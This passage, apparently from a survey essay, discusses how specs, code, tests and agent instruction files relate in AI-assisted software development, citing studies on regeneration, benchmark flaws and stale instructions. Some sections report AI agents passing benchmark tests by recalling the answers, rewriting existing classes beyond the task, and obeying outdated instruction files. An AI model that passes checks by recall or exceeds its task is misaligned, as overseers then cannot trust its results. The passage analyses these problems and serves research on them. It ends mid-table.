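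Their alternative is to detect the inconsistency, find its cause and then choose what to do. The cause is easier to find if the team has a history of edits with an owner for each one. The team can resolve the inconsistency straight away, or it can do one of the following:

- Ignore it, if a repair would cost more than the risk justifies.
- Defer it, and mark the affected passages so that others know the question is open.
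- Circumvent it, if the consistency rule was wrong. Perhaps the 60 applies only to bank staff, whom the spec didn't mean to cover.
- Ameliorate it, by adding information that makes it less harmful.

They saw an example of amelioration in the software requirements for the International Space Station. A flowchart was supposed to illustrate a passage of text, but the two had diverged as people revised the document. The specification ran to about 300 pages, and a typical review raised several hundred issues, so fixing everything would have cost too much. The developers left the text and flowchart as they were and added a one-sentence note that the text was definitive wherever the two differed. In the terms used here, the note made the text the authoritative artifact. Readers could still use the flowchart for an overview.

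Tolerating inconsistencies can also be dangerous, as Nuseibeh and colleagues show with the Ariane rockets. The Ariane 4 software was required to handle every exception, meaning every error that interrupts a calculation, but its developers switched off the handling of some exceptions to save memory and time. They analysed the risk and concluded, correctly, that the numbers on an Ariane 4 flight would never grow large enough to cause one of these errors. Engineers then reused the software in Ariane 5, which flew a different trajectory. The numbers did grow too large, and the rocket was lost. Nobody had repeated the analysis for the new trajectory, and no tool had warned the engineers that the earlier decision depended on Ariane 4's trajectory.

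A tolerated inconsistency therefore needs a note of why people accepted it and what would make them reconsider. Resolved inconsistencies also need attention, because a later change to the specification can reopen them, as Easterbrook and Nuseibeh point out in *Using ViewPoints for Inconsistency Management* (1996). This is a lot of bookkeeping, and faster work adds to it. In *Consistency management in industrial continuous model-based development settings*, Jongeling, Ciccozzi and colleagues (2022) studied thirteen industrial settings and found that shorter development cycles were associated with more pressing consistency problems. Agents shorten the cycle further. They could also do much of the bookkeeping, since a language model can look for contradictions in ordinary prose, but only if they are instructed to report mismatches rather than remove them.

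Tolerating most differences between artifacts would waste effort. If an agent renames a function and the documentation still has the old name, nobody's interests are at stake and an automatic repair is fine. The case for delaying a repair is strong when the difference affects what users experience and nobody knows who chose each value.

### Why agreement does not supply authority

Better synchronisation rules won't tell a team which value to keep. In Stevens's notation, a consistency relation R is a set of pairs of artifacts that count as agreeing. If R requires the spec and the code to have the same time limit, (30, 60) is outside R, while (30, 30), (60, 60) and (45, 45) are inside it. R doesn't rank these pairs, and it includes (45, 45) even though nobody asked for 45. A stricter relation, or one that covers more artifacts, would exclude more combinations, but it could single out one value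 only if somebody had already written that value into the rule or into an artifact that the tool may not change.

Consistency is still worth having, because artifacts that contradict each other can't all be right. David, Syriani and Vangheluwe (2023), in *Model consistency as a heuristic for eventual correctness*, treat it as a guide towards a correct system rather than proof that the system is correct. An artifact's authority has to come from a decision, and some decisions have better reasons than others. The space station's developers had a good reason for theirs, since the flowchart was meant to represent the text. Letting the latest edit win is convenient, but when an agent made that edit, its date is no evidence that a person wanted the change.

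## What are the arguments for giving authority to the spec, the code or the tests?

Many supporters of AI coding tools would give authority to the spec, because people can read it and agents can write the rest. Others would choose the code, because it covers everything the system does, or the tests, because a computer can apply them without interpreting prose. The computer scientist Peter Naur argued in 1985 that no document is enough, because the essential knowledge of a program is in the minds of the people who built it.

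### Three levels of authority for a spec

Spec-driven development always begins with a spec, but teams differ in what they do with it once the code exists. *Understanding Spec-Driven-Development* (Böckeler, 2025) distinguishes three levels, and *Spec-Driven Development* (Piskala, 2026) recommends a use for each.

| Level | What happens to the spec once the code exists | What people edit to change the system | Where Piskala recommends it |
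|---|---|---|---|
| Spec-first | The team may discard it or let it go out of date | Mainly the code | Prototypes, one-off features and first versions |
| Spec-anchored | The team maintains it and uses tests to keep the code in line with it | The spec and the code | Most production systems |
| Spec-as-source | A tool regenerates the code from it after every change | Only the spec | Fields with trusted generators, such as embedded control |

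Piskala's main argument for writing a spec applies at every level. If a developer asks an agent to "add photo sharing to my app", the agent has to guess the file formats, the size limit and who may delete a picture. A spec can settle these points in a few sentences before any code exists, and someone who doesn't program can check them.

Piskala also wants the spec to remain the authority when the code doesn't match it. In Piskala's view, the team should fix the code if the spec is valid, and update the spec if it was wrong or incomplete. This is sensible, but it assumes that the team has some other way to find out whether the spec is valid. If the spec has 30 minutes and the code has 60, the team still has to find out whether 30 is correct.

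Böckeler tried three tools in September 2025 and found they gave the spec different roles. Amazon's Kiro links each item in its tasks file to numbered requirements. In all the examples Böckeler found, a set of Kiro's files was used for a single piece of work, which makes the tool mostly spec-first. GitHub's Spec Kit begins with a "constitution", a file of principles that apply to every change, and then has the agent write a spec, a plan and tasks. GitHub describes the specs as living documents, but the tool opens a new branch for each one, so Böckeler suspects a spec lasts only as long as the change it describes.

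The Tessl Framework, then in private beta, came closest to spec-as-source. Each spec corresponded to one code file, which had a do-not-edit comment. Tessl could also generate a spec from an existing code file. A team that starts this way gives authority to a spec derived from the old code, so the spec describes what that code did, including its mistakes.

Even a careful sequence of documents doesn't guarantee that the agent will use each one as intended. In Böckeler's trial of Spec Kit, the agent made notes on the classes that already existed in the project. It later treated those notes as a specification for new classes and wrote all the classes again. Turner's point that one text can have two uses applies here, since the notes were meant as a description but the agent followed them as a norm.

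### Programs rebuilt from their specs

If agents can rebuild a program from its spec whenever they need to, people have less reason to preserve the code. Monperrus (2026), in *Bootstrapping Coding Agents*, tested this on a program that is itself a coding agent:

1. Monperrus prompted a language model to write a spec for a coding agent. The result was 926 words long and covered the agent's command-line arguments, how it should handle conversations and errors, and the loop in which it calls tools and reads the results.
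2. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, received this spec and the instruction "implement the spec in a single python file". It produced a working agent, agent₀, which needed no manual edits.
3. Agent₀ received the same spec and the same instruction, and produced agent₁.

Monperrus checked both programs against the spec by hand and compared the result to a compiler that can compile itself. On this view, the spec is the stable artifact and the code is a build product. Reviewers should concentrate on the spec, because an error in it will reach every later version of the program.

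However, the program was small. Agent₀ calls a language model to write code, so its success depended on that model as well as the spec, and Monperrus reports that older and smaller models fail at the task. A language model had also written the spec. The manual check could show that the programs matched the spec, but not that the spec described what anyone wanted.

Di Santi asks why anyone should keep writing high-level source code if no person will read it. Di Santi's spec would include requirements, contracts, interfaces, tests and performance goals. Besides the access-control program described earlier, the experiment included a pricing engine that applies volume discounts and sales tax. The model GPT-5.6 Luna wrote ten versions from one frozen spec, and each version passed all 1,013 test cases.

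Ten successes are weak evidence of reliability. A process that failed a quarter of the time would still have about a 1 in 18 chance of succeeding ten times in a row. The pricing engine also stores no data, whereas an agent that replaces a program holding years of customer records may lose design decisions those records depend on. Di Santi calls this danger "regeneration amnesia".

In *AfterVibe*, Paltenghi and Chandra (2026), two researchers at Meta, tested regeneration on 72 changes that developers had made in ordinary work by conversing with a coding agent. For each change, a language model read the conversation and the finished code and wrote a spec. A second agent, which saw neither, then implemented the spec, starting from the repository as it was before the change. The new code could earn three points for passing tests from the original session, two for satisfying a list of behavioural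 checks, and one if a language model judged that it fitted the intent of the conversation. The average score was 5.06 out of 6, and rose to 5.74 after the system revised the specs.

One of the changes was to a tool that deletes leftover records. The recovered spec led to a perfect score. The developer's own summary was clear enough for a colleague, but it led to a score of 0.5 because it omitted rules such as counting a failed read separately from a failed delete.

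The recovered specs were on average 5.6 times shorter than the code changes. They could be short because the second agent read the rest of the repository, where it found the names, conventions and interfaces it needed. The experiment therefore supports Paltenghi and Chandra's proposal that people review a change through its spec, but it doesn't show that a company could keep the specs and discard the repository. Since the model derived each spec partly from the finished code, a mistake the developer had overlooked could also pass through the spec into the rebuilt version.

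### How detailed the spec has to be

Many different programs can satisfy the same paragraph of English, so critics of spec-as-source conclude that a spec precise enough to settle every behaviour would itself be code, and no easier to write. Gabriella Gonzalez argues this in *A sufficiently detailed spec is code* (Haskell for all, 2026). The example is Symphony, OpenAI's program for coordinating coding agents. OpenAI publishes a spec for it and invites people to build their own version. The spec is a sixth as long as OpenAI's own implementation and includes lists of database fields, a formula for the delay between retries and whole functions in pseudocode.

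Gonzalez still did not get a working program from the spec. Claude Code wrote a version in Haskell, and Gonzalez had to ask it to fix several bugs. Once the error messages stopped, the program ran but made no progress on a request to create an empty repository. This was one attempt in a fairly uncommon language, so the failure may be due more to the agent than to the spec.

Other experiments show specs growing as people try to control the result. Böckeler generated code several times from one Tessl spec, got different code each time, and made the spec more and more specific to reduce the variation. Di Santi's pricing spec fixes the rounding rule, every discount tier and every tax rate, but doesn't settle whether a program should accept "us-ca" for "US-CA". *Disposable Implementations* (Treude, 2026) describes an experiment by Bartz-Beielstein in which Claude Opus 5.5 rebuilt a deleted module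 three times. All three versions passed the 37 evaluations. The module had 239 lines, while the records used to rebuild and check it had 805. Even without the 453 lines of evaluation code, the records were longer than the module.

The critics' argument is decisive only if the owner cares about every behaviour. Most owners don't mind what a program's variables are called or how its files are arranged, and a spec can be much shorter if it leaves such things open. The rebuilt changes at Meta differed considerably in detail and still scored well. Monperrus advises teams to treat any behaviour that the spec doesn't describe as intentionally undefined, which is safe only if somebody knows in advance which behaviours matter.

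### What only the code contains

For a system with many users, it is hard to know which behaviours matter. Hyrum's law, named after the software engineer Hyrum Wright, holds that with enough users, somebody will depend on every observable behaviour of an interface, regardless of what is documented. Suppose the spec for the savings website requires a list of the customer's accounts but doesn't specify their order. The code has always put the oldest account first, and a popular budgeting app treats the first account as the main one. An agent that rebuilds the site from the spec may list the accounts alphabetically, which would meet the spec but break the app.

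A published spec can reduce this problem by telling users what they may rely on. According to *Specification-driven design*, systems without one can acquire an "implementation-defined surface", an unplanned interface that exposes internal details. But Hyrum's law applies to documented interfaces too, because users can observe and rely on behavior that the documentation doesn't cover.

Code may also preserve lessons that people have forgotten. Treude imagines a service whose developers added a retry safeguard after a production failure but never documented or tested it. Agents that rebuild the service from its requirements and tests will leave out the safeguard. The new version will pass every check, but the old failure can happen again.

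Code also leaves less room for interpretation. In *LM2Alloy* (2026), language models wrote formal specs from documentation and, separately, from source code. The results from documentation varied more than twice as much from run to run as those from code. Sharing the same code also lets people investigate the same bugs. LeadDev's *Can you trust the spec?* (2026) warns that if users have agents generate their own versions of a program, they will have no canonical version for debugging or security work.

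These are good reasons to study the code before replacing it, and to trust it over the spec about what the system currently does, but they are weaker reasons to treat its behaviour as correct. A retry safeguard and a leftover debugging setting can look much alike in a source file, since both can be unexplained lines that change what happens. Deciding which to keep requires information from outside the code. LM2Alloy found a bug in a project called Flipper by comparing the two formal specs, one of which listed a condition as something to check while the other listed it as an assumption. This comparison would not have been possible if the only spec had been derived from the code.

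Treude also recounts a migration, reported by Timson, in which agents replaced 86 connected services, about half a million lines of code, with a single program. The old code served as the specification, including its bugs. This is reasonable during a migration, when users expect everything to work as before, but as a permanent policy it would make every old bug a requirement.

Hyrum's law helps the owners predict whom a change will affect, but it doesn't make the code right, and they may decide to make the change anyway. If some savers rely on 60-minute sessions, the bank has a reason to warn them before it shortens the limit. It might still care more about protecting savers who use library computers.

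### Tests as the standard

A test is as exact as code, but its purpose is to check the program. A computer can run it after every change, and the same test can work on both an old program and its replacement. Timson's team ran one set of tests on both the old services and the new program. Customers can read some tests too, because tools such as Cucumber run scenarios written in near-ordinary English. A scenario might say that if a cart is empty and the user adds an item, the cart should contain one item. Piskala recommends treating these scenarios as the authoritative description of a feature.

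However, tests cover only some of the situations a program will encounter. A site that logs everyone out after ten seconds would pass the savings website's 31-minute test. Some test suites are much worse. Timson's team had to discard its first generated suite because it checked nothing.

Property-based tests cover more ground by checking a general statement on many random inputs. In Di Santi's pricing engine, for instance, every order had to satisfy

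subtotal − discount + tax = total

A program that never gives a discount and never charges tax also satisfies this equation. To rule that program out, the experiment needed an independent calculation of the right answers.

Tests can also require things that nobody asked for. The best evidence comes from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 tasks from open-source Python projects. In each task, an agent receives a description of a problem and the code from before the developers fixed it. The agent's solution has to pass hidden tests from the developers' fix. Three engineers reviewed every task in 2024 to remove unfair ones.

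OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a closer audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found material problems in the tests, the description or both in 59.4% of the tasks:

- In 35.5%, the tests were too narrow and enforced a particular implementation. One task asked pylint, a tool that analyses Python code, to show type hints in its diagrams. The tests import a function named `get_annotation`, which the description doesn't mention. A solution without a function of that name fails before the tests have looked at any diagram.
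- In 18.8%, the tests were too wide and covered functionality missing from the description. One task, from the mathematics library SymPy, described a single missing root in the results of a function. The developers had fixed two other problems in the same change, and the tests check all three.
- The other 5.1% had miscellaneous problems.

*Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues, 2026) points out that the 59.4% figure does not apply to the whole benchmark. OpenAI selected tasks that a strong model kept failing, and an unfair test is one reason a model would fail. If the remaining 362 tasks were all sound, the rate for the full benchmark would be about 16%.

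Gerek and colleagues add two cases from the web framework Django. In the first, the description is of a crash caused by a year outside the valid range. Thirteen of fifteen AI systems extended the code that already handled other malformed dates, but all fifteen failed because the tests require the exact text "0-0-0", which isn't in the description. In the second case, the tests were too lenient. Developers wanted a default sort order to stop affecting how a database query groups its results. One system's solution also stopped sort orders that a programmer had explicitly requested from affecting the grouping, and it still passed the tests.

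An agent can sometimes pass an unfair test because it remembers the answer. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the reviewers considered almost impossible. One needed an `edit_only` parameter that the description did not explicitly require. The model's written reasoning mentioned that Django had introduced this parameter around version 4.1.

OpenAI recommended another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and then audited that as well. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken and withdraws the recommendation. Some tests were too strict, and others checked so little that incomplete solutions could pass.

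This evidence makes tests in general look somewhat worse than they are. The developers wrote these tests to confirm a particular change in a project where they could discuss the details with each other, not to define what every acceptable solution must do. A team that wants its tests to be the authority can write them for that purpose and avoid checking the names of internal functions. It would still have to decide which behaviours to require, and the Django cases show how easily experienced developers can require too much or too little.

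### The theory in the builders' minds

Naur's argument in *Programming as Theory Building* challenges all of these choices. He held that the knowledge needed to understand and extend a program belongs to the people who developed it, and that neither code nor documentation can fully convey this knowledge, which he called a theory. People with the theory can explain how the program relates to the world, why each part is the way it is, and how to adapt the program to a new demand.

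Naur supported this with the case of a team that wanted to extend another group's compiler. The team had the complete code and good documentation, and could ask the original developers for advice. It still proposed additions that would have spoiled the compiler's design, and the original developers saw this immediately. Naur concluded that a program dies when the people who hold its theory disperse. He thought a new team should often discard the old code and solve the problem from scratch.

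This sounds like regeneration, but Naur's reason for it was that the new team would acquire a theory by doing the work. If an agent does the work, the people get new code without that experience. Treude quotes Piccoli's warning that software "becomes legacy immediately upon creation" when an agent makes detailed design decisions without telling anyone, because neither the developer nor the agent gains the understanding.

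The experiment at Meta is evidence against the strongest version of Naur's claim. Agents that had taken no part in the original sessions implemented most of the changes successfully from a written spec and the existing repository, so documents and code can convey enough for many modifications. Naur was worried about harder changes, which could work and still damage the design. The tests at Meta did not measure that kind of damage.

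An agent can also read unfamiliar code and explain why each part is there, but its explanation is a guess based on the code. The agent that set the limit to 60 minutes may have had no reason for it. If it did have one, the next agent can learn it only from a record of the earlier session.

People can, however, know how the program relates to the world without having built it. Staff at the bank who have never opened the login module may know that many savers use library computers. *The Impact of GenAI on the Future of Requirements Engineering* (Breaux and Singhal, 2026) notes that people often don't realise they have such knowledge, or struggle to put it into words. Needs that nobody has written down are unlikely to appear in a language model's training data, so an agent would have to ask about them.

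People are an inconvenient authority because they forget, change jobs and disagree with each other, and they can't be consulted in an automated check. But when agents built everything, the owners' knowledge of what the system is for may be the only part of Naur's "theory" of the program that any person has ever held.

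## Who writes the specs in practice, and do they stay true?

A spec is good evidence of intent only if somebody who knew the intent wrote it or read it carefully, and people have kept it up to date since. Researchers now have data on both points from public repositories, company code, interviews and a university course. A repository records which account committed a file and when, but not who came up with its sentences or whether anyone read them. Practitioners can describe in interviews how they work, but that doesn't show how common their habits are.

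### Who drafts the specs and who reads them

Agarwal and colleagues built the SpecMine collection by searching GitHub for files named spec.md or specs.md. They found 470,795 of these in 73,030 repositories, 92% of them first committed in 2026. Many came from homework, copied templates and brief experiments, so for most of the analysis they used 266 repositories that had at least ten stars, an open-source licence, a recognisable spec tool and ten or more commits touching specs. About 78% of the files in this sample came from one tool, OpenSpec, so the repository results mostly describe its users. The researchers also interviewed 21 practitioners, eight of whom had built spec tools, and analysed 99 Reddit posts and comments.

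According to the interviews, agents draft most specs. Nearly all the participants supplied the intent, had an agent write the spec and then reviewed the result. They wrote specs themselves mainly for their most uncertain work. Some gave the agent requirements documents from colleagues, and others had it question them about what they wanted. Five participants had specs that an agent or tool had derived from existing code.

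An agent's draft can still help people express their intent. Several participants said reading it exposed gaps in their thinking, and one reads each draft asking "is that what I want?" This works only if people read the draft. Of the 13 participants who used spec tools without having built one, three reviewed specs in full, six read them partially or skimmed them, and four left the review mainly to other agents. Those who read specs in full typically worked in organisations where several colleagues reviewed each one.

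One tool maker said that the problem statement, key decisions and acceptance criteria (the conditions for accepting the result) state the intent, while the rest is background for the agent. On that view it can be reasonable to skip the background, but the reader will miss any decision the agent has put there, such as a 60-minute limit in a paragraph about the session store.

The repositories also suggest that people mostly write specs alone. In the sample, 98.3% of spec files had a single author, and in 63% of the repositories only one person had ever touched a spec. Bots wrote 68.5% of the 1,731 GitHub comments on specific lines of a spec, and people started only 112 discussions. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because colleagues may discuss a spec in a meeting or a chat, and a single name on a commit doesn't show whether that person or an agent wrote the text.

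### A class that had to write specs first

*Is This Code Mine?* (Pinto, Freitas and Ribeiro, 2026) provides a more detailed record of authorship. It covers 18 pairs of students in a university course who had a week to build and publish an application of at least 100,000 lines with coding agents. The students had to commit a dated spec for each part before committing its code. They also had to label every commit with the spec it implemented and with either the agent that produced it or "handwritten".

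Agents committed 191 of the 277 specs, or 69%. The students labelled only three as handwritten and left 83 without a label. At least four of those 83 also came from an agent, according to the team's saved prompts. The rules allowed this, since they required specs to come first but did not require students to write them. Some students put very little into the specs, and one prompt read, in full, "you can write the spec".

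The agents' specs looked better than the unlabelled ones. They were longer, and 91% had acceptance criteria, compared with 73% of the unlabelled specs. A complete, well-organised spec is therefore poor evidence that a person thought about its contents.

In a survey of 33 of the students, a third agreed that the spec was truly theirs, and 48% agreed that it described the system they had wanted. The median student claimed half the ideas but only a fifth of the code. The students may have misremembered who did what. Among the 15 whose own commits carried labels, the share of the code a student claimed was unrelated to the share of commits labelled as partly or wholly handwritten. The labels were also crude and didn't show how much of a file a student had edited.

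The specs were only loosely connected to the code. Students or their agents added 14% of the specs in the same commit as the code, and edited only 12% of them after implementation began. Commits that named an existing spec accounted for 39% of the added lines.

That last figure is hard to interpret because three teams reached the size target with generated padding. In one project, 99.5% of the lines were padding that the application never used, but all of them counted as traced because the commits named a spec. In another, padding made up 97% of the lines, and nearly all of it counted as untraced. A link from code to a spec helps people find the reason for a change, but it doesn't prove that the spec required that code.

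One team backdated its specs. Its original history had 39 commits and no specs. On the last day, a student asked the agent for specs "created from the first day of commit in the repository". The team handed in a history with 75 commits, 22 of which added specs, and three of the specs were dated before the repository existed. Pinto and colleagues discovered this from GitHub's activity log, which records when somebody replaces a project's history. It's unclear from a single team working towards a grade how common backdating is, but anyone with control of a repository can rewrite its commit dates, so those dates don't prove that a spec came before the code.

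### What the specs contain

The makers of spec tools mostly want a spec to describe what to build and leave the design for another file. OpenSpec and Spec Kit both give users this guidance. Agarwal and colleagues used a language model to assess 1,000 documents from their repository sample, and estimated that 77.6% of specs contained implementation detail and 58.2% had at least a full section of it. Users said in interviews that they added such detail when they doubted the agent's ability, or when it couldn't know about an internal interface or business rule.

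This detail may help the agent today but cause trouble later. Three quarters of the specs with this detail named particular classes, functions, files, data structures or library versions. If a developer renames a function, a sentence in the spec becomes false even though users notice no change. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that more detailed specs decay sooner, which is plausible, but they did not measure it. The detail also complicates letting the spec prevail over the code. A team might reasonably want its 30-minute limit to prevail, but not want an agent to restore the old name of the function that enforces it just because the spec still uses that name.

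Specs can also fall behind because people don't write them for every change. An estimated 82% of the specs described new features, and practitioners said they usually skipped the process for bugs and small tasks. One said that for urgent repairs "there is no time for spec-driven development and the whole flow". If nobody updates the spec after such a repair, the result is spec decay.

### Why commit counts cannot show decay

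In the repository sample, 81.5% of spec files had one recorded commit. Many of these files were never supposed to change, so the figure alone doesn't show that people neglect their specs. OpenSpec keeps a capability spec for each part of the system, which should describe its current behaviour. It also writes a separate spec for each change and archives it as a historical record when the work is done. The sample contained 19,067 archived changes and 6,644 capability specs. About 95% of the archived changes had one recorded commit, compared with 47% of the capability specs.

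The counts also miss revisions. The file histories that the researchers retrieved start at a file's most recent move, and OpenSpec moves every change spec when it archives it, so earlier edits are not counted. Developers may also combine several edits into one commit before sharing them. The counts can also overstate revision, because a second commit may only correct a typo.

Even a perfect count of a spec's commits would not show whether the spec is true. A spec with one commit may be accurate because nobody has changed the behaviour it describes, and one with ten may still give the wrong time limit. To measure decay, researchers would need to find behaviour that changed while its description stayed the same. Agarwal and colleagues did not attempt this but suggest it for future research.

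For now, the evidence that specs and code diverge comes mainly from practitioners. Eight of the 21 interviewees described agents departing from a spec during implementation, seven described specs going stale as the code changed, and only one described both. The interviewer asked about a problem only after a participant raised it, so others may have had the same problems. Some participants built their own checks to catch later divergence, but these were costly and, when agents ran them, unreliable. One participant's verification command worked about half the time.

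### Rules that the code never followed

*Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (Ghimire and Damian, 2026) compares instruction files, rather than specs, with code. The study covers 3,602 files from 3,346 open-source projects and checks two kinds of statement. Path claims name a file or folder in the project. Dependency rules restrict which parts of the program may use which other parts or outside libraries, for example by forbidding code that runs in the browser from importing code that runs on the server.

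Teams and their agents can evidently keep simple descriptions current. Ghimire and Damian estimate that 2.2% of the path claims were real errors, compared with 3.5% in the same projects' README files, which introduce a project to human readers. When a path disappeared and made a claim outdated, somebody corrected or removed the claim in 61% of cases, usually in the same commit that changed the code.

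The dependency rules had a different history. A program checked 184 of them against the code, both on the day each rule was written and at the end of the study. Of these, 129 held at both points, and only four held at first but were broken later. The program flagged the other 51 as already broken when they were written, and human review confirmed 33 of those.

In 26 of the 33 confirmed cases, all the code that broke the rule was older than the project's first instruction file. One file told agents not to import MUI, a library of interface components, because "we are actively removing it". The project had 132 such imports when the rule was written and 74 at the end of the study. Another file banned a standard Go library from business code. That code imported the library in 107 places, and all 107 imports were still there at the end. Ghimire and Damian suggest that many of these rules describe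 the architecture a team wants.

In these mismatches, existing code already broke the rule when the team wrote it, whether or not the team knew. This differs from implementation drift and spec decay, which both begin with a text that was right about what people wanted, followed by a change or a mistake in the code. An agent told to repair drift might delete the rule and discard the team's goal, or replace all 107 imports and start a migration that nobody had scheduled. In Turner's terms, the rule may be a good norm but a false theory of the program. The better repair is to mark the rule as a goal and list the old code that is allowed to break it for now.

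A team can detect such cases by checking a statement against the code as it was when the statement entered the repository. If the two already disagreed, later changes to the code can't have caused the mismatch. The team should also verify that the checking program tests what the rule means. In most of the 18 flagged cases that human review did not confirm, the program had tested something else, often because it had missed an exception.

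These results don't show that drift is rare, because the median observation period was only 67 days and the checker missed violations in five of 40 sampled rules that it had passed. A rule about imports also differs from a spec of what users experience, such as a session limit. If someone writes that limit into a spec before any code exists, no code can violate it on the first day.

### How often teams revise instruction files

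*Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026) quotes two other figures on instruction files in a single paragraph: 73.8% of AI configuration files in 441 company repositories never changed after their first commit, and 23.0% of 356 public repositories had instruction files with stale references. The figures come from separate studies that measured different things, but read together they can easily give the impression that most instruction files are out of date.

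*A Few Pages of Markdown* (Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is the source of the 73.8%. It studied 441 private repositories from 27 companies. The figure is a share of files, and more than half of the repositories had no such files. The files included tool settings, reusable commands and definitions of specialised agents as well as general instructions. The researchers followed them for about 14 months at most, so a file created in the last few weeks of that period had little time to need an edit. They did not check whether the unrevised files were wrong.

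The 23.0% comes from *Context Rot in AI-Assisted Software Development* (Treude and Baltes, 2026). The researchers used an existing tool to search instruction files for stale references, which are names of functions, files and other code elements that were in the code when the instruction file was first committed but have since disappeared. The tool found at least one in 82 of 356 repositories. Most affected repositories had only one or two, and the tool flagged 1.27% of the 18,048 verifiable references as stale. One researcher checked 50 of the flagged references by hand and found that 32 were genuinely stale. The tool also missed references added in later edits. Treude and Baltes therefore treat the 23.0% as a sign that such tools can find the problem, not as a precise estimate of how common it is.

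Other studies found much more editing than Denisov-Blanch and colleagues did. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026), a census of 22,854 popular, active repositories, found that four in five sets of instructions changed after their creation, according to Ghimire and Damian. *Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files* (2026) reports that four in ten files had only one modification event. It also reports that people tended to update CLAUDE.md files along with the code, while they mostly added new text to AGENTS.md files.

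| Source | What the researchers counted | Share with no recorded revision |
|---|---|---|
| Denisov-Blanch and colleagues | AI configuration files in private company repositories | 73.8% |
| *Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files* | Instruction files in four formats | About 40%, counting files with a single modification event |
| Ghimire and Damian | Instruction files in open-source projects | 38% |
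| *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* | Sets of instructions in popular, active repositories | About 20% |

The percentages probably vary partly because of the choice of projects, since a popular open-source project has more contributors who might notice a wrong instruction. The kinds of file also differ. No single figure describes instruction files in general, and none of these percentages is an error rate.

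An outdated line in an instruction file can do harm even if someone corrects it fairly soon. Xu and Wu describe how the database company Supabase moved its dashboard to version 19 of the interface library React. For the next 13 days, the repository's instructions for agents still listed version 18 and included a warning against the newer version's patterns. For 24 days, an instruction file in the repository of OpenAI's Codex included a direction to update a document that no longer existed. Maintainers eventually fixed both files, but in Xu and Wu's experiments agents usually followed such files even when the files contradicted the code.

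## How does one misunderstanding spread through artifacts derived from each other?

An outdated line in an instruction file can mislead every agent that reads it. A misunderstanding can spread further when agents also write one artifact from another. Suppose the bank's product manager wants sessions on the savings website to end after 30 minutes without activity, but types "end sessions after half an hour". An agent takes this to mean half an hour after login and writes that into the spec. A second agent implements it. A third reads the code and writes a test that logs in, keeps clicking for 31 minutes and expects a refusal. The spec, code and test now agree, but a saver who spends 45 minutes on an application form loses what they entered.

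### A chain from intent to tests

These artifacts form a chain:

intent → request → spec → code → tests

Information theory sets a limit on what can pass along it. The mutual information of X and Y, written I(X; Y), measures how much knowing Y reduces one's uncertainty about X. Let X be what the manager wants, Y the spec and Z the code. If the agent that writes the code learns about X only through Y, then

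I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

Under the data-processing inequality, code derived from a spec can't hold more information about what the manager wants than the spec does, and tests that an agent writes from the code alone can't hold more than the code does. An agent that carries every rule over exactly loses nothing, but no amount of reasoning about the spec will recover a wish that left no trace in it.

An agent may still appear to recover the author's intent. If the spec gave a limit of 30 hours, an agent might well guess that the author meant 30 minutes, because its training data described many login systems. That guess comes from knowledge of what people usually want, so anyone with that knowledge could have made it from the same spec. It is less likely to help where this bank wants something unusual.

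Suppose 100 statements describe what people want from a feature, and each of the four steps from intent to tests preserves 95% of the statements that reach it. About 81 statements would reach the tests (0.95⁴ ≈ 0.81).

| Artifact | Statements left if each step reads only the previous artifact | Statements left if each step works from the request |
|---|---|---|
| Request | 95 | 95 |
| Spec | 90 | 90 |
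| Code | 86 | 90 |
| Tests | 81 | 90 |

The 95% is only an illustration. The calculation assumes the same rate at every step, although a few awkward statements may cause most of the losses, in which case the first step would lose many of them and later steps would lose fewer. It also assumes that lost statements never come back, that agents add no rules of their own, and that every statement matters equally. If the losses are independent, the chance that all ten statements of a small feature reach the tests is only about 13%.

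The last column shows the effect of rereading the request. When every agent works from the request, each artifact is at most two steps away from intent, and about 90 statements survive in each. An agent that compares the request with the previous artifact could do better, because it may notice in one what it missed in the other. It still can't preserve more than 95, since the other five statements never reached the request. In the example, "without activity" was one of those five, so rereading would not have saved the application form, and somebody had to ask the manager.

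### A spec that its own code cannot fail

If an agent writes the spec from finished code, checking the code against that spec can't expose a misunderstanding about intent.

The extreme case is a spec that describes the code perfectly. For a program C and a condition P that holds before it runs, the strongest postcondition, sp(C, P), is the most precise statement that is true whenever the program finishes. The program's results satisfy a spec Q exactly when

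sp(C, P) ⇒ Q

Code C satisfies a spec with precondition P and postcondition Q if sp(C, P) ⇒ Q, where sp(C, P) is the strongest postcondition of C given P. If someone computes the spec from the code, then Q is sp(C, P), and the check becomes sp(C, P) ⇒ sp(C, P), which holds for every program, including incorrect ones.

Here is the check for three versions of the login module:

| Limit in the code | Spec computed from the code | Does the code meet that spec? | Does it meet "closed after more than 30 minutes without activity"? |
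|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | Open for up to 30 minutes without activity, then closed | Yes | Yes |
| 60 minutes | Open for up to 60 minutes without activity, then closed | Yes | No |
| None | Always open | Yes | No |

The third column would contain the same answers whatever the bank wanted, so a pass in that column is not evidence of what the bank wanted. The spec in the last column didn't come from the code, so the check there can fail.

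An agent's description of a program is usually less exact than a strongest postcondition, so it is worth comparing with the code because the agent may have misread something. The team can also keep the description to notice later changes in behaviour. But neither check can show whether 60 minutes was right.

### How much survives a round trip through prose

Researchers use round trips to measure how accurately a language model describes a program. The model describes the program in prose, a model or a person rebuilds it from that description alone, and tests compare the rebuilt program with the original.

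*InverseCoder* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports an early experiment in which two small models described solutions to basic Python problems. GPT-4 then rebuilt the solutions from these descriptions and got 74% right with one model's descriptions and 79% with the other's. People rebuilt 30 of them and got 87% and 80% right, respectively. This suggests that GPT-4 sometimes misread an adequate description, although 30 problems is a small sample.

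In *From Reading Code to Reading Spec*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tried this on whole projects. Their system, PROOF, writes a structured description of every function and class, including what each one calls and which errors it raises. For Seaborn, a plotting library of about 29,000 lines, the descriptions totaled almost 127,000 words. A model then rebuilt each project without seeing its source code. The table gives the share of the original's passing tests that the rebuilt version also passed.

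| Project | First attempt | After two rounds of repair |
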